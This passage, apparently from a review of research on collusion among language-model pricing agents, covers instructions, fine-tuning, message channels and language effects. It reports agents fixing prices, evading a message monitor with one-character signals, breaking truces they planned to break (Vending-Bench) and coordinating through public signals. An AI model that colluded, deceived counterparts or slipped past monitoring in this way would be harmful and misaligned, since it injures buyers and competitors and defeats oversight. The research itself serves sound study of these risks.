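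The program that issued fines checked for the same specialisation and concentration that determined the tiers, so agents could improve their tier by spreading their output, regardless of prices. The researchers also tried several versions of the enforcement system before the final runs, but they report results for only one ban text.

That text may have been hard to follow because it prohibited specialisation but also told each firm to maximise its own profit, which can conflict. If a rival makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, a firm's most profitable reply for that round is 57.5 units of its own cheaper product and 10 of the other. This reply involves no coordination, yet its specialisation is 158 per cent above the Nash value, enough for tier 4. Two firms that kept replying this way would move back towards the Nash equilibrium, but an agent could reasonably be unsure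 what the notice required.

The threat of penalties also did not prevent all violations. The program took action in 81 of the 90 enforcement runs and imposed 427 fines. Many agents apparently changed their behaviour only after being sanctioned, and some continued to incur sanctions.

### A ban that pushed prices close to cost

Keppo and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek-R1 agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, greatly lowered prices in their price-setting market. Two patient agents priced 22 per cent above the Nash level without this instruction. With it, they charged 1.044 on average, which was 29 per cent below the Nash level and only slightly above cost.

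The ban also affected agents that had not been colluding. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.033 once they received the instruction. The agents could find the Nash price, so inability probably does not explain why prices fell so far. The agents may have treated any substantial margin as a sign of collusion.

One exception was the condition in which agents had less market data. Under the ban, their average price was 1.444, just 2 per cent below the Nash level.

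Such low prices would be costly for a deployer. In Fish and colleagues' market, which has almost the same Nash price, two firms that both charged 1.044 would each earn about a tenth of their competitive profit. A deployer would probably remove an instruction that pushed prices this low.

The two experiments used different models, games and ban texts, so any of these could explain the conflicting results. The game may matter because an agent that sets a price can obey a ban in an obvious way, by charging less, while an agent that chooses quantities of two products has to work out which combination counts as competitive.

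### A warning, a hidden penalty and a third seller

Garra tested three ways to reduce the high prices that DeepSeek-V3.1 agents charged under P1. The first was a two-sentence warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. The warning did not prohibit anything, and no penalty followed.

The second was a penalty that the agents were never told about. In each period, a program calculated each firm's overcharge, which was its sales multiplied by how far its price exceeded the Nash price. The program kept a running total of past overcharges, giving less weight to older ones, and deducted a share of this total from the firm's profit. The share grew as average prices over the last 25 periods moved towards the monopoly level.

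The third was an additional seller that charged a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52. Its presence lowered the two agents' Nash price from 1.47 to 1.39.

Garra ran each version seven times per prompt:

| Intervention | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | P1 price index | P1 runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
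| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning reduced the gap between P1 prices and the Nash price by more than half, but prices in six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. Under P2, where prices had been below the Nash price, the average price rose slightly.

These estimates are uncertain. Garra's published tests compare P1 with P2 under each intervention and do not compare the interventions with the baseline. If prices vary between runs as much as they did in the baseline (a standard deviation of about 0.2), the p-value for the effect on P1 prices is roughly 0.19 for the warning and 0.06 for the hidden penalty. If the warning's true effect is as large as estimated, a tester would need about 30 runs with the warning and 30 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

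Lower prices also reduced profits. If both firms had charged the average P1 price throughout, each would have earned about 31.2 per period without intervention and 26.6 with the warning. With the hidden penalty, each would have kept about 22.6, close to the competitive profit of 22.3. The penalty took only 4.7 per cent of the P1 agents' profits in the final 50 periods, so most of the loss came from lower prices.

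The hidden penalty changed profits without adding any text, which partly fills a gap in *Institutional AI*. Garra searched the agents' notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had inferred that a regulator existed. Agents can apparently respond to a financial penalty without being told about it.

However, the agents still had an incentive to collude. Under the penalty formula, two firms that held the monopoly price would each keep about 17.4 per period, less than under competition. If both charged 1.65, each would keep about 26.9, well above the competitive profit. The agents charged less than 1.65, so they may simply have responded to falling profits without finding the most profitable price they could sustain together.

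### Changing the objective by training

A developer can train a model to pursue a new objective instead of describing it in the prompt. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They had first tried describing these preferences in prompts for simple economic games, but the model responded little to payoffs and cooperated at high rates whichever preference the prompt described.

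They then fine-tuned two versions, which means that they trained the existing model further on a small set of examples. Each version learned from 400 worked solutions to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting. The solutions for the rational version maximised the player's own expected payoff. Those for the moral version maximised

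0.5 × own payoff against the expected opponent + 0.5 × own payoff if the opponent acted the same way

The second term represents a Kantian principle, that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

Lu and colleagues next placed the models in the market of Fish and colleagues, with P1 as the collusion-leaning prompt and P2 as the competition-leaning one. They completed three runs of 300 periods for each pairing and prompt, and averaged prices over the last 20 periods.

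| Pair of agents | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 | 0.310 |
| Rational | 1.726 | 1.475 | 0.252 |
| Moral | 1.639 | 1.436 | 0.203 |

Both trained versions charged less than the original model under each prompt, and the wording affected them less. However, they still charged well above the Nash level of 1.47 under P1. When a moral agent faced a rational one under that prompt, they charged 1.683 and 1.656. Three runs per cell are too few for firm conclusions, because the many prices within a run are not independent observations.

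The results also do not match the models' training objectives. A firm that asks which price would be best for it if its rival charged the same would choose the monopoly price. In a single-period pricing game, a firm that gives this consideration half the weight charges about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for a purely self-interested firm. The moral agents should therefore have charged more than the rational ones, but they charged less under both prompts.

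Lu and colleagues describe the moral agents' low prices under P2 as consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That interpretation works if the agents also considered buyers, but the training objective counted only the two players. Some other effect of the training may have lowered prices. Training a third version of GPT-4o on the same number of examples, none of them related to strategy, would show whether the economic content mattered.

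### Which instructions have evidence behind them

The evidence that instructions can reduce collusion is most consistent for those that describe competitive conduct. GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o all charged less under prompt P2 than under P1, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o still charged more than the Nash price under P2. Without a neutral prompt for comparison, P2's own effect is unknown.

The evidence for changing agents' objectives is stronger when the change is specific. Stating a short horizon worked for DeepSeek-R1 agents, but a general preference for earlier profit barely affected GPT-4 agents. Fine-tuning looks promising, but its effect has been shown in only a handful of runs and has no clear explanation.

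The evidence on bans is the least consistent, with results ranging from almost no effect on market division to prices near cost. A deployer cannot assume that a ban will make prices competitive, or that it will be harmless if prices are already competitive.

Compliance notices often mix these approaches. The notice in *Institutional AI*, for example, combined a ban with a description of independent competition and a reminder to maximise profit. A tester can separate the effects of these parts with a factorial design. The design should include a base prompt that already produces competitive prices, to show whether the added text pushes prices too low.

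Controlling an agent's instructions does not control everything it reads. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Market Signal Injection* that text inserted into market data can also move prices.

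## What happens when agents can message each other

A message channel makes explicit collusion possible. In the earliest experiments, it also raised prices from halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels to almost the monopoly level. Later results were more mixed, and in some experiments agents used messages to deceive each other.

### The first experiments with GPT-4

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, placed two GPT-4 agents in the linear market where the Nash price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Each agent saw the last 20 periods in full and averages going back up to 400 periods, and revised a written strategy every 20 periods. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own profit and explore different prices, and that the game was not zero-sum and the goal was not to beat the other player.

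In the version with messages, the agents could exchange messages on any topic up to three times at the start of each period. They then set their prices at the same time.

Prices settled at about 7 without messages and close to 8 with them. The table shows what each price implies if both firms charge it.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Final price | about 7 | close to 8 |
| Price index | 0.5 | 1 |
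| Profit per firm | 3,500 | 3,600 |
| Collusion index | 0.75 | 1 |
| Time until collusion was stable | over 300 periods | under 50 periods |

Buyers paid about 14 per cent more when the agents could message each other, but the firms earned less than 3 per cent more. The agents already earned most of the available profit without messages.

For the last row, Han and colleagues counted collusion as stable once prices had stayed between 6 and 8 for 100 periods, with an average change of less than 0.5. Agents that could message each other entered this range quickly but took about 1,000 periods to get close to 8.

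These results come from very few runs. The paper's appendix lists two 800-period runs without messages in the main set-up and one 1,200-period run with messages.

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) completed five runs per setting and found the same pattern. Without messages, the agents began to adjust their strategies after about 200 periods, and their prices settled near 7 by period 400. With messages, they made explicit price agreements within the first 30 periods, then gradually raised prices towards 8. These agreements covered broad price ranges at first and later set specific prices.

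The second study extends the first, so it is not an independent replication. The first paper's three authors all worked on the second, which used the same version of GPT-4 and the same benchmark prices. Runs ended as soon as prices had looked collusive for 200 periods, so any later breakdown in collusion would have gone unseen.

The effect of messaging also depends on the model. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-3.5 agents message each other, prices moved erratically and never settled. They saw similar behaviour from Gemini Pro and Claude 2 and left all three models out of the main experiment. These models and GPT-4 are now several generations old.

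### Banning messages after period 400

Both papers also report an experiment in which the researchers took the first 400 periods of a run with messages and continued from there for another 200 periods without them. Prices stopped fluctuating almost at once and settled between 7 and 8. In the original run, where the agents kept messaging each other, prices continued to rise slowly until they were close to 8.

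Wu and colleagues conclude that communication caused prices to rise to the monopoly level. The comparison supports this, since the two versions had the same history and prices kept rising only in the version with messages.

The ban did not make prices competitive, however. The agents still had their price history and written strategies from 400 periods of conversation. They also had only 200 periods to adjust, while agents that had never talked needed about 400 to settle. Prices might have ended lower in a longer run.

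A deployer that closes a channel after agents have used it therefore can't count on prices falling to the level they would have reached without the channel. A tester could measure how much the agents' notes and history matter by closing the channel in two sets of runs and clearing the notes and history in only one of them.

### How messages can raise prices

Messages can help agents reach and keep a high price, although they do not change demand or costs and so do not change the profit from undercutting. The linear market illustrates four ways they can help.

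Agents can use messages to agree on a target price. Repeated play can sustain many prices above 6, and agents that do not know the demand formula have to search for the best one. If one agent proposes charging 8, both can skip part of that search and aim for the same price. Two agents that learn separately may settle on different prices.

Messages also let an agent announce a price increase before making it. Suppose both firms charge 7 and each earns 3,500. If firm 1 alone raises its price to 7.5, its profit falls to 3,300 and its rival's rises to 3,750. If both move to 7.5 together, each earns 3,575. Firm 1 therefore loses 200 in each period that its rival waits, but it can avoid this loss if the rival believes its announcement and raises its price at the same time. This may explain why the agents without messages stopped near 7.

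After one firm deviates, a message can reassure the other. Suppose both firms charge 8 and firm 1 tries 7.5 for one period to learn about demand. Its rival's profit drops from 3,600 to 3,300, and the rival cannot tell from prices alone whether this was an experiment or the start of a price war. If the rival retaliates and both firms end up at 6, each loses 400 per period. Explaining the experiment in advance can prevent this. Han and colleagues found that the agents often discussed such experiments before trying them. With messages, prices varied more, but price wars were less likely.

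Finally, an agent can threaten to punish a price cut. It can tell its rival in advance that it will respond to any cut by charging 6 for several periods, which the rival could otherwise learn only by undercutting. A single period at 6 is too short to deter a cut, so the agent has to threaten at least two.

Economists call these messages cheap talk, because sending them costs nothing and nobody enforces them. An agent can agree to charge a price of 8 and then undercut its rival. Like tacit collusion, an agreement made by message still depends on the agents being patient and expecting punishment if they undercut.

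### Permission to talk and instructions to cooperate

Letting agents talk about anything tests something different from instructing them to discuss profit. Han and colleagues allowed open-ended discussion without directing the agents to any topic, and the sample message, "Smart agents are awesome!", had nothing to do with prices. The agents brought up pricing themselves within the first 20 periods.

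Wu and colleagues also tested a version that encouraged the agents to cooperate. These agents signalled cooperation from the start of their conversations. They reached the monopoly price faster and with less fluctuation than agents that had permission but no encouragement, which also reached it eventually.

Even permission may act as a hint, since an agent that can contact only its competitor may infer that it is meant to coordinate. A channel also adds text to the prompt and extra turns in which the model can reason about the market. Either change could affect prices, whatever the messages contain. A tester can separate these effects by adding one element at a time:

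| Condition | What the agents can do | What comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | Set prices only | |
| Unrelated talk | Exchange messages about a topic other than the market | Effect of extra text and turns |
| Permission | Discuss anything or stay silent | Effect of being free to discuss prices |
| Suggested topic | Discuss how to increase profit | Effect of directing attention to profit |
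| Encouragement | Discuss how to cooperate | Effect of asking for cooperation |

The experiments by Han and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues cover the first, third and last rows but not the second, so part of the effect they attribute to communication could come from the extra turns.

The effect of permission may also depend on the rest of the instructions. In Han and colleagues' runs without messages, agents told to price aggressively alternated between collusion and price wars, while agents given no suggestion about how to behave barely changed their prices. The researchers did not repeat these variations with a message channel, so testers cannot assume that messages would have the same effect under every set of instructions.

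### Seller messages in a double auction

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in a different kind of market. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Sellers posted asking prices and buyers posted bids. When a bid was at least as high as an ask, the lot sold at the price halfway between them.

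In the condition with messages, each seller could choose each round whether to send one message to all the others, who read it in the next round. The sellers' instructions did not mention collusion. The researchers used GPT-4.1 and completed ten sessions with messages and ten without.

Later experiments varied the sellers' models and added two kinds of outside pressure. The table's last column is estimated by dividing total seller profit by the average margin over the $80 cost.

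| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total seller profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 (85.15–87.30) | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | 96.26 (95.84–96.60) | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 (95.65–96.55) | 450 | 28 |
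| GPT-4.1 sellers, varied buyers | 91.44 (89.57–93.22) | 603 | 53 |
| Mixed sellers, varied buyers | 89.37 (87.82–90.97) | 638 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, varied buyers | 88.63 (86.33–90.97) | 536 | 62 |

When sellers could message each other, they consistently asked for more than $90, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Without messages, they stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds.

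The evidence that messages raised the prices buyers paid is weaker. The average trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the intervals overlap, and their widths imply a p-value of about 0.08. Sellers earned less with messages, but profits varied so much between sessions that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Higher asks did not bring higher profits, apparently because buyers often refused them. Sellers who could message each other seem to have made about half as many trades as sellers who could not. Each missed trade also lost $20 of value that a buyer and a seller could have shared, so the sellers' coordination may have harmed both sides of the market.

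Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but this benchmark is less firm than a Nash price. With five identical sellers and five identical buyers trading one lot each, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, and $90 is the midpoint, where the two sides share the gains equally. Comparing prices across conditions is still informative, but an average a dollar above or below $90 doesn't establish whether the sellers colluded.

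The researchers also asked another language model to rate how strongly each seller's reasoning showed an intention to coordinate. Ratings were higher when sellers could send messages. The researchers did not give the rating model the messages, but they did give it the sellers' notes, which could refer to messages from others. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the fact that sellers were talking, rather than a stronger intention to collude.

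#### Different models

GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, who lowered their asking prices more readily to secure trades. Mixed groups of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers had an average trade price between those of the two single-model groups, but they earned the highest total profit, probably because they completed more trades.

All of these sellers could send messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much messaging changes each model's behaviour. The buyers' models also mattered. GPT-4.1 sellers earned 451 in the first experiment and 603 in this one, where some buyers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

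#### Oversight and urgency

In the oversight condition, the instructions warned sellers that a new system was monitoring their messages and that they could lose their trading licence for colluding. A separate agent rated the sellers' messages for collusion in every round. If this agent gave the highest rating, a program limited all sellers' messages to five characters for the rest of the session and added a second warning.

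Oversight lowered the average trade price from $90.52 to $86.24, which was below the price without messages. The result does not show whether the warning or the character limit was responsible, because sellers were subject to both. After the limit took effect, some sellers still sent very short messages, such as "wait" or a single arrow.

In the urgency condition, the chief executive of the sellers' company messaged them that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if they did not maintain healthy margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26, and adding oversight made almost no difference.

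This result does not necessarily mean that pressure made the sellers collude more, because the message changed their objective. An agent judged on its average price has a reason to refuse cheaper trades even if it ignores its competitors. Testing the same message on sellers that cannot communicate would show how much of the increase depends on communication.

Oversight lowered prices when sellers were pursuing ordinary profit, but it had no visible effect once their instructions rewarded high prices. A deployer's compliance notice may fail in the same way if a later instruction contradicts it.

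### How often people and agents can talk

For a human comparison, Lee and Hoffman (2025), in *How much you talk matters*, put people into groups of three in which the lowest bid won the sale. Participants could not communicate during the first ten rounds, and Lee and Hoffman report that every group converged to zero profit. In the next ten rounds, participants could text each other before every round or only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round, depending on their group.

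All the groups tried to raise prices once they could text. Only those that could text before every round kept prices high, and they moved towards the price that maximised their joint profit. Lee and Hoffman conclude that cheap talk works only when people can converse or monitor each other continuously.

In this design, groups that texted more often also had more conversations in total. Over ten rounds, groups that texted before every round had ten conversations, while those that texted before every fifth round had two. The second group may have failed because the gaps between conversations were too long or because there were too few conversations. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to spread the same number of conversations over different lengths of time.

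*Bertrand_AI* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026) repeated and extended this experiment with language models. The published dataset contains 240 groups of three agents, divided among six communication frequencies. Half the groups combine Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other half contain three Gemini agents. There are 20 groups of each type at each frequency, and the totals imply that every group played 30 rounds. The files include prices, profits, all the messages and a one-sentence reason for each price.

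The dataset's description gives no results, so it does not show whether agents need to talk as often as people do. The files would allow a good test, but two features of the design limit what they can show:

- The dataset holds 21,600 observations of individual agents, but only the 240 groups are independent of each other. With 20 groups in each condition, a comparison between two frequencies has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Smaller effects could easily go unnoticed.
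- All the single-model groups use Gemini. If they price differently from the mixed groups, the cause could be Gemini's own behaviour and not the similarity of the agents. Groups made up entirely of Claude or GPT-4o agents would be needed to tell.

The record also appears to misdate the simulations. It gives their dates as March and April 2025, but Anthropic released its first Claude 4 models in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 later. March and April 2026 would fit the publication date of 8 May 2026. Anyone using the data should confirm the dates and model versions with Jun Yeong Lee before treating the results as evidence about a particular model.

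Other research on people suggests that the form of communication matters as well as its frequency. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) summarises the literature as showing that structured, limited communication usually produces small, temporary gains from collusion, while free-form conversation produces large and lasting ones. Most language-model experiments use free-form channels. A channel that carries only a proposed price might have a much smaller effect, at least if agents resemble people in this respect.

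The same paper reports that the effect of communication disappeared when the researchers changed the discount rate so that collusion was only barely sustainable. This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which conversation can help players choose between outcomes that their incentives support but cannot create those incentives. A tester could look for the same pattern in language models by letting agents with a short time horizon message each other. If prices rise anyway, the agents are probably following social habits of agreement rather than calculating their interests.

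Messages may matter more in markets with more firms, where tacit coordination is harder. Han and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested only duopolies, where agents could already raise prices substantially without messages. Future experiments could also vary the number of firms, as Fonseca and Normann (2012) did in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, which compared human markets of different sizes with and without communication.

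### Agreements that agents make and break

Agents that can message each other do not always use this to keep prices high. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which models manage competing vending machines. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes a 2026 version with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models ran machines on the same street for a simulated year and could negotiate by email.

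Early in the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other agents to accept a minimum price of $2.15 per drink, then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 later proposed truces that, according to its reasoning logs, it planned to break at once to drain its rivals' cash. It broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Claude Opus 5 also offered its rivals cheap stock if they charged the prices it demanded.

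These agents explicitly agreed on prices, but the agreements did not necessarily raise them. Counting agreements in the messages would therefore overstate the harm to buyers, and looking only at prices might miss attempts to collude. Because there was no comparison without email, the case does not show whether communication raised or lowered prices overall.

The agents' objective may explain much of the difference from earlier experiments. Han and colleagues told agents that beating the other player was not the goal, while the Vending-Bench models had to maximise profit and outperform their competitors. In the linear market, a firm that wants only to maximise its lead over a single rival should charge 5, which is below the Nash price of 6, whatever the rival charges. Two such firms cannot both gain from an agreement, because any increase in one firm's lead reduces the other's.

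Each Vending-Bench model faced two rivals and also had to maximise profit, so it still had some reason to cooperate. But an instruction to outperform rivals probably makes agreements less stable. A tester who includes one may underestimate how much agents that pursue only their own profit would collude.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, covers more models but provides weaker evidence about prices. Three buyers and three sellers took part in eight-round auctions and could send each other private messages. The instructions gave no purpose for the messages and told agents they could stay silent. Agents from all the developers in the study proposed minimum prices, and some suggested taking turns to win.

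The model o3, which was also one of the models tested, scored each game from 0 to 10 for evidence of illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 75 per cent for Grok 4 to 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta, with Claude Opus 4 at 36 per cent and GPT-4o at 23 per cent. The study does not report how many games these percentages are based on.

The study has no comparison condition without messages, so it cannot show how much the agents' proposals changed prices. Its instructions may also have encouraged misconduct by describing each agent as solely an execution algorithm and explaining that a separate system handled risk checks. An agent could have concluded that complying with the law was not its responsibility.

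In some games, agents could not message others on their own side of the market, and sellers coordinated with buyers instead. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller arranged to ask for 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 52. The low ask and high bid helped ensure that the two were matched.

This may not be collusion. Sellers and buyers normally negotiate prices, and 52 could be a reasonable deal for both. The deal might still harm competitors by shutting them out of trades, but a scoring system that treats every coordinated price as misconduct will also flag ordinary bargaining.

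### Coordination without a message channel

Removing direct communication may not be enough to stop agents from coordinating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), which describes experiments on groups of Claude agents, lists collusion among the problems found, alongside coordination failures and sabotage. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026) reports that agents in its pricing games coordinated around minimum prices even after researchers removed direct communication.

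In *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the research, 冷眸 (2026) adds that the agents used public signals to do this, and notes that agents built on the same model tend to make similar decisions. Two copies of one model may therefore set the same price with little or no signalling, which makes it harder to tell whether a public signal caused the match.

Agents can signal to each other through prices alone. Agrawal and colleagues counted it as tacit collusion when a seller in the double auction lowered its ask by one cent during a lull to show that it was willing to cooperate. A tester who wants to rule out communication should therefore check everything that one agent can write and another can read, including product descriptions, the reasons given for price changes and the final digits of prices. Rounding prices to a coarser grid would prevent some of this signalling, but agents could still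 signal with larger price changes.

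## Whether the choice of language, English or another, changes prices

Neves and Bussmann ran pricing agents in both English and Portuguese. Agents charged more in Portuguese than in English when they could not message each other, and less when they could. The published figures appear to come from one run per condition, so chance could explain either difference. Larger studies of simpler games show that language affects agents' behaviour, but the direction varies between models.

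### The English and Portuguese pricing experiment

Neves and Bussmann published their experiment in *Stanford Computational Antitrust* in April 2026. They used the linear market, where the Nash price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8, and adapted the code that Han, Wu and Xiao had written for GPT-4. The basic run lasted 400 periods.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played in both English and Portuguese, while Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, played only in Portuguese. Maritaca trains its models further on Brazilian text, and Neves and Bussmann infer that Sabiá-3 builds on Meta's Llama 3.

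The experiment had three set-ups:

- Neutral agents had instructions to maximise profit and could not send messages.
- Active agents read an extra sentence: "You are encouraged to actively explore your price to obtain more profit".
- Active agents with messages read the same sentence and could also talk before setting prices. Their instructions encouraged them to discuss anything that might maximise their profit.

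Because neutral agents never had a message channel, only a comparison between the two active set-ups can show the effect of messages. Neves and Bussmann instead compare active agents that had messages with neutral agents that did not, so the groups differ in both agent type and messaging.

The table gives each firm's median price and mean profit. Its last two columns are recalculations that do not appear in the paper. In this market, the average price equals 14 minus one hundredth of average sales per firm, and the collusion index is calculated from the mean profits.

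| Agents | Model and language | Median prices | Mean profits | Average price (recalculated) | Collusion index (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Gemini, English | 6.80, 6.20 | 3,171, 3,184 | 6.41 | −0.06 |
| Neutral | Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10, 7.00 | 3,546, 3,443 | 7.12 | 0.74 |
| Neutral | Sabiá, Portuguese | 7.49, 7.36 | 3,430, 3,421 | 7.19 | 0.56 |
| Active | Gemini, English | 7.30, 7.30 | 3,331, 3,411 | 7.00 | 0.43 |
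| Active | Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30, 8.30 | 3,555, 3,560 | 7.98 | 0.89 |
| Active | Sabiá, Portuguese | 7.01, 8.90 | 4,413, 2,208 | 7.90 | 0.28 |
| Active, messages | Gemini, English | 6.79, 6.82 | 3,076, 3,094 | 6.19 | −0.29 |
| Active, messages | Gemini, Portuguese | 4.95, 5.44 | 2,704, 2,753 | 5.36 | −1.18 |
| Active, messages | Sabiá, Portuguese | 7.02, 7.21 | 3,105, 3,093 | 6.55 | −0.25 |

The means cover the whole run, including early periods when agents were still trying out prices, so the index can understate how collusive the final prices were.

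### Prices without messages

Gemini agents charged more in Portuguese than in English, by 0.70 when neutral and 0.98 when active.

For neutral agents, the collusion index differs by 0.79 between English and Portuguese, but much of that gap comes from price swings, which reduce profits. Prices had a standard deviation of about 1.2 in English and about 0.5 in Portuguese. If both pairs of agents had charged their average prices throughout, the index would have been 0.37 in English and 0.80 in Portuguese, so the difference in average prices explains a little over half of the gap.

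For active agents, early price-testing explains most of the gap in profits. In English, both firms charged less than 6 in about 45 early periods, then settled at about 7.30 from period 50. The collusion index is 0.88 if both firms charge 7.30 and 0.98 if both charge the Portuguese median of 8.30. Both pairs therefore ended close to full collusion, although buyers paid about 14 per cent more at the Portuguese price.

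Of Sabiá's two active agents, one charged about 7 and earned 4,413 per period, while the other charged about 8.90 and earned 2,208. Their average price was almost at the monopoly level, but the second agent could have earned about 3,600 by cutting its price to 6.25. This looks more like one agent exploiting the other's mistake than like collusion. Neves and Bussmann suggest that Sabiá-3 may underestimate how many customers leave when prices rise. That cannot fully explain the result, because both agents ran on Sabiá-3 and only one overpriced.

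### Prices with messages

Among active agents, average prices were lower with messages than without them, by 0.81 for Gemini in English, 1.36 for Sabiá and 2.62 for Gemini in Portuguese. GPT-4 agents in the same market had used messages to raise prices to almost 8. Neves and Bussmann report that their agents coordinated cautiously and took about 150 periods to raise prices above 6.

All three collusion indices are negative, but only Gemini's Portuguese agents charged less than the Nash price on average. The other two pairs charged more than 6 on average and lost profit because their prices varied so much. If their prices had been steady, their indices would have been 0.18 for Gemini in English and 0.47 for Sabiá.

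### Where the paper's text and tables disagree

Neves and Bussmann write that, with messaging, Gemini achieved higher prices and profits in Portuguese than in English, but their table shows the opposite. The sales figures in the annex match the table's low Portuguese prices and profits, so a mistyped price cannot explain the contradiction. Either the sentence is wrong or the table's language labels are swapped.

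They also conclude that supracompetitive prices emerged in every scenario. This conflicts with the table even if someone swapped the labels, because one of the two Gemini pairs still had median prices well below 6. The claim that prices rose above 6 after about 150 periods also conflicts with the table. If Gemini's Portuguese agents had stayed above 6 for the remaining 250 periods of a 400-period run, their median prices would have been above 6.

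Other details also need checking before anyone reuses the results:

- The paper states that the active instruction increased profits, but Sabiá's average profit fell from 3,425 to 3,311.
- It lists median profits "per firm" of about 7,000. Two firms together can earn at most 7,200, so these figures are probably totals for both.
- It reports that active English agents priced above 6 in 94 per cent of periods. If both firms charged less than 6 in about 45 of 400 periods, the share could be no higher than 89 per cent.
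- The convergence tables for neutral and active agents are identical in every entry, which may be a copying error.

The original price logs would settle most of these questions.

### How much a single run can show

Neves and Bussmann chose what they call representative runs to guide their discussion. They do not state how many runs they completed or how much average prices varied from run to run. The standard deviations in their tables describe price changes within a run, so they do not show whether a second run would have ended at the same prices.

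In Garra's experiment, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2, or 44 per cent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. In the linear market, 44 per cent of that distance is about 0.9. With that much variation, two runs with identical instructions would differ by about 1.0 on average. Gemini's English and Portuguese prices differ by 0.70, 0.98 and 0.83 in the three comparisons, so chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Gemini 2.0 Flash may vary less than Garra's DeepSeek-V3.1 agents did, but only repeated runs can show whether it does.

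Another limitation is that the difference between Sabiá's prices and Gemini's English prices could come from the model, the language or both. Comparing the two models in Portuguese removes the difference in language, but finding out whether language affects Sabiá's prices requires running Sabiá in English too.

The missing runs would be cheap. A basic run cost about $0.18 with Gemini and $1.51 with Sabiá. Thirty neutral Gemini runs in each language would cost about $11 in total, and 30 Sabiá runs in English about $45. Runs with messages would cost more because the agents also read their past conversations.

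### Language in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most other evidence on language comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which resembles a pricing game with only two prices. Suppose firms in the linear market can charge only 6 or 8. Each earns 3,600 if both charge 8, and 3,200 if both charge 6. If they charge different prices, the firm charging 6 earns 4,000 and the firm charging 8 earns 2,400. Charging 8 corresponds to cooperating, and charging 6 to defecting.

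*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in five languages. In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds without exchanging messages and knew when the game would end. The researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The table averages their published cooperation rates over the ten payoff scales, so each figure covers 400 games.

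| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| Average | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 55% |

Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese, while Grok cooperated most in it. Such differences largely cancel out across models, so the average cooperation rate for each language ranges only from 55 to 62 per cent. In the researchers' analysis, the model alone explains 45 per cent of the variation between conditions, the interaction between model and language explains 17 per cent, and language alone explains 1.5 per cent.

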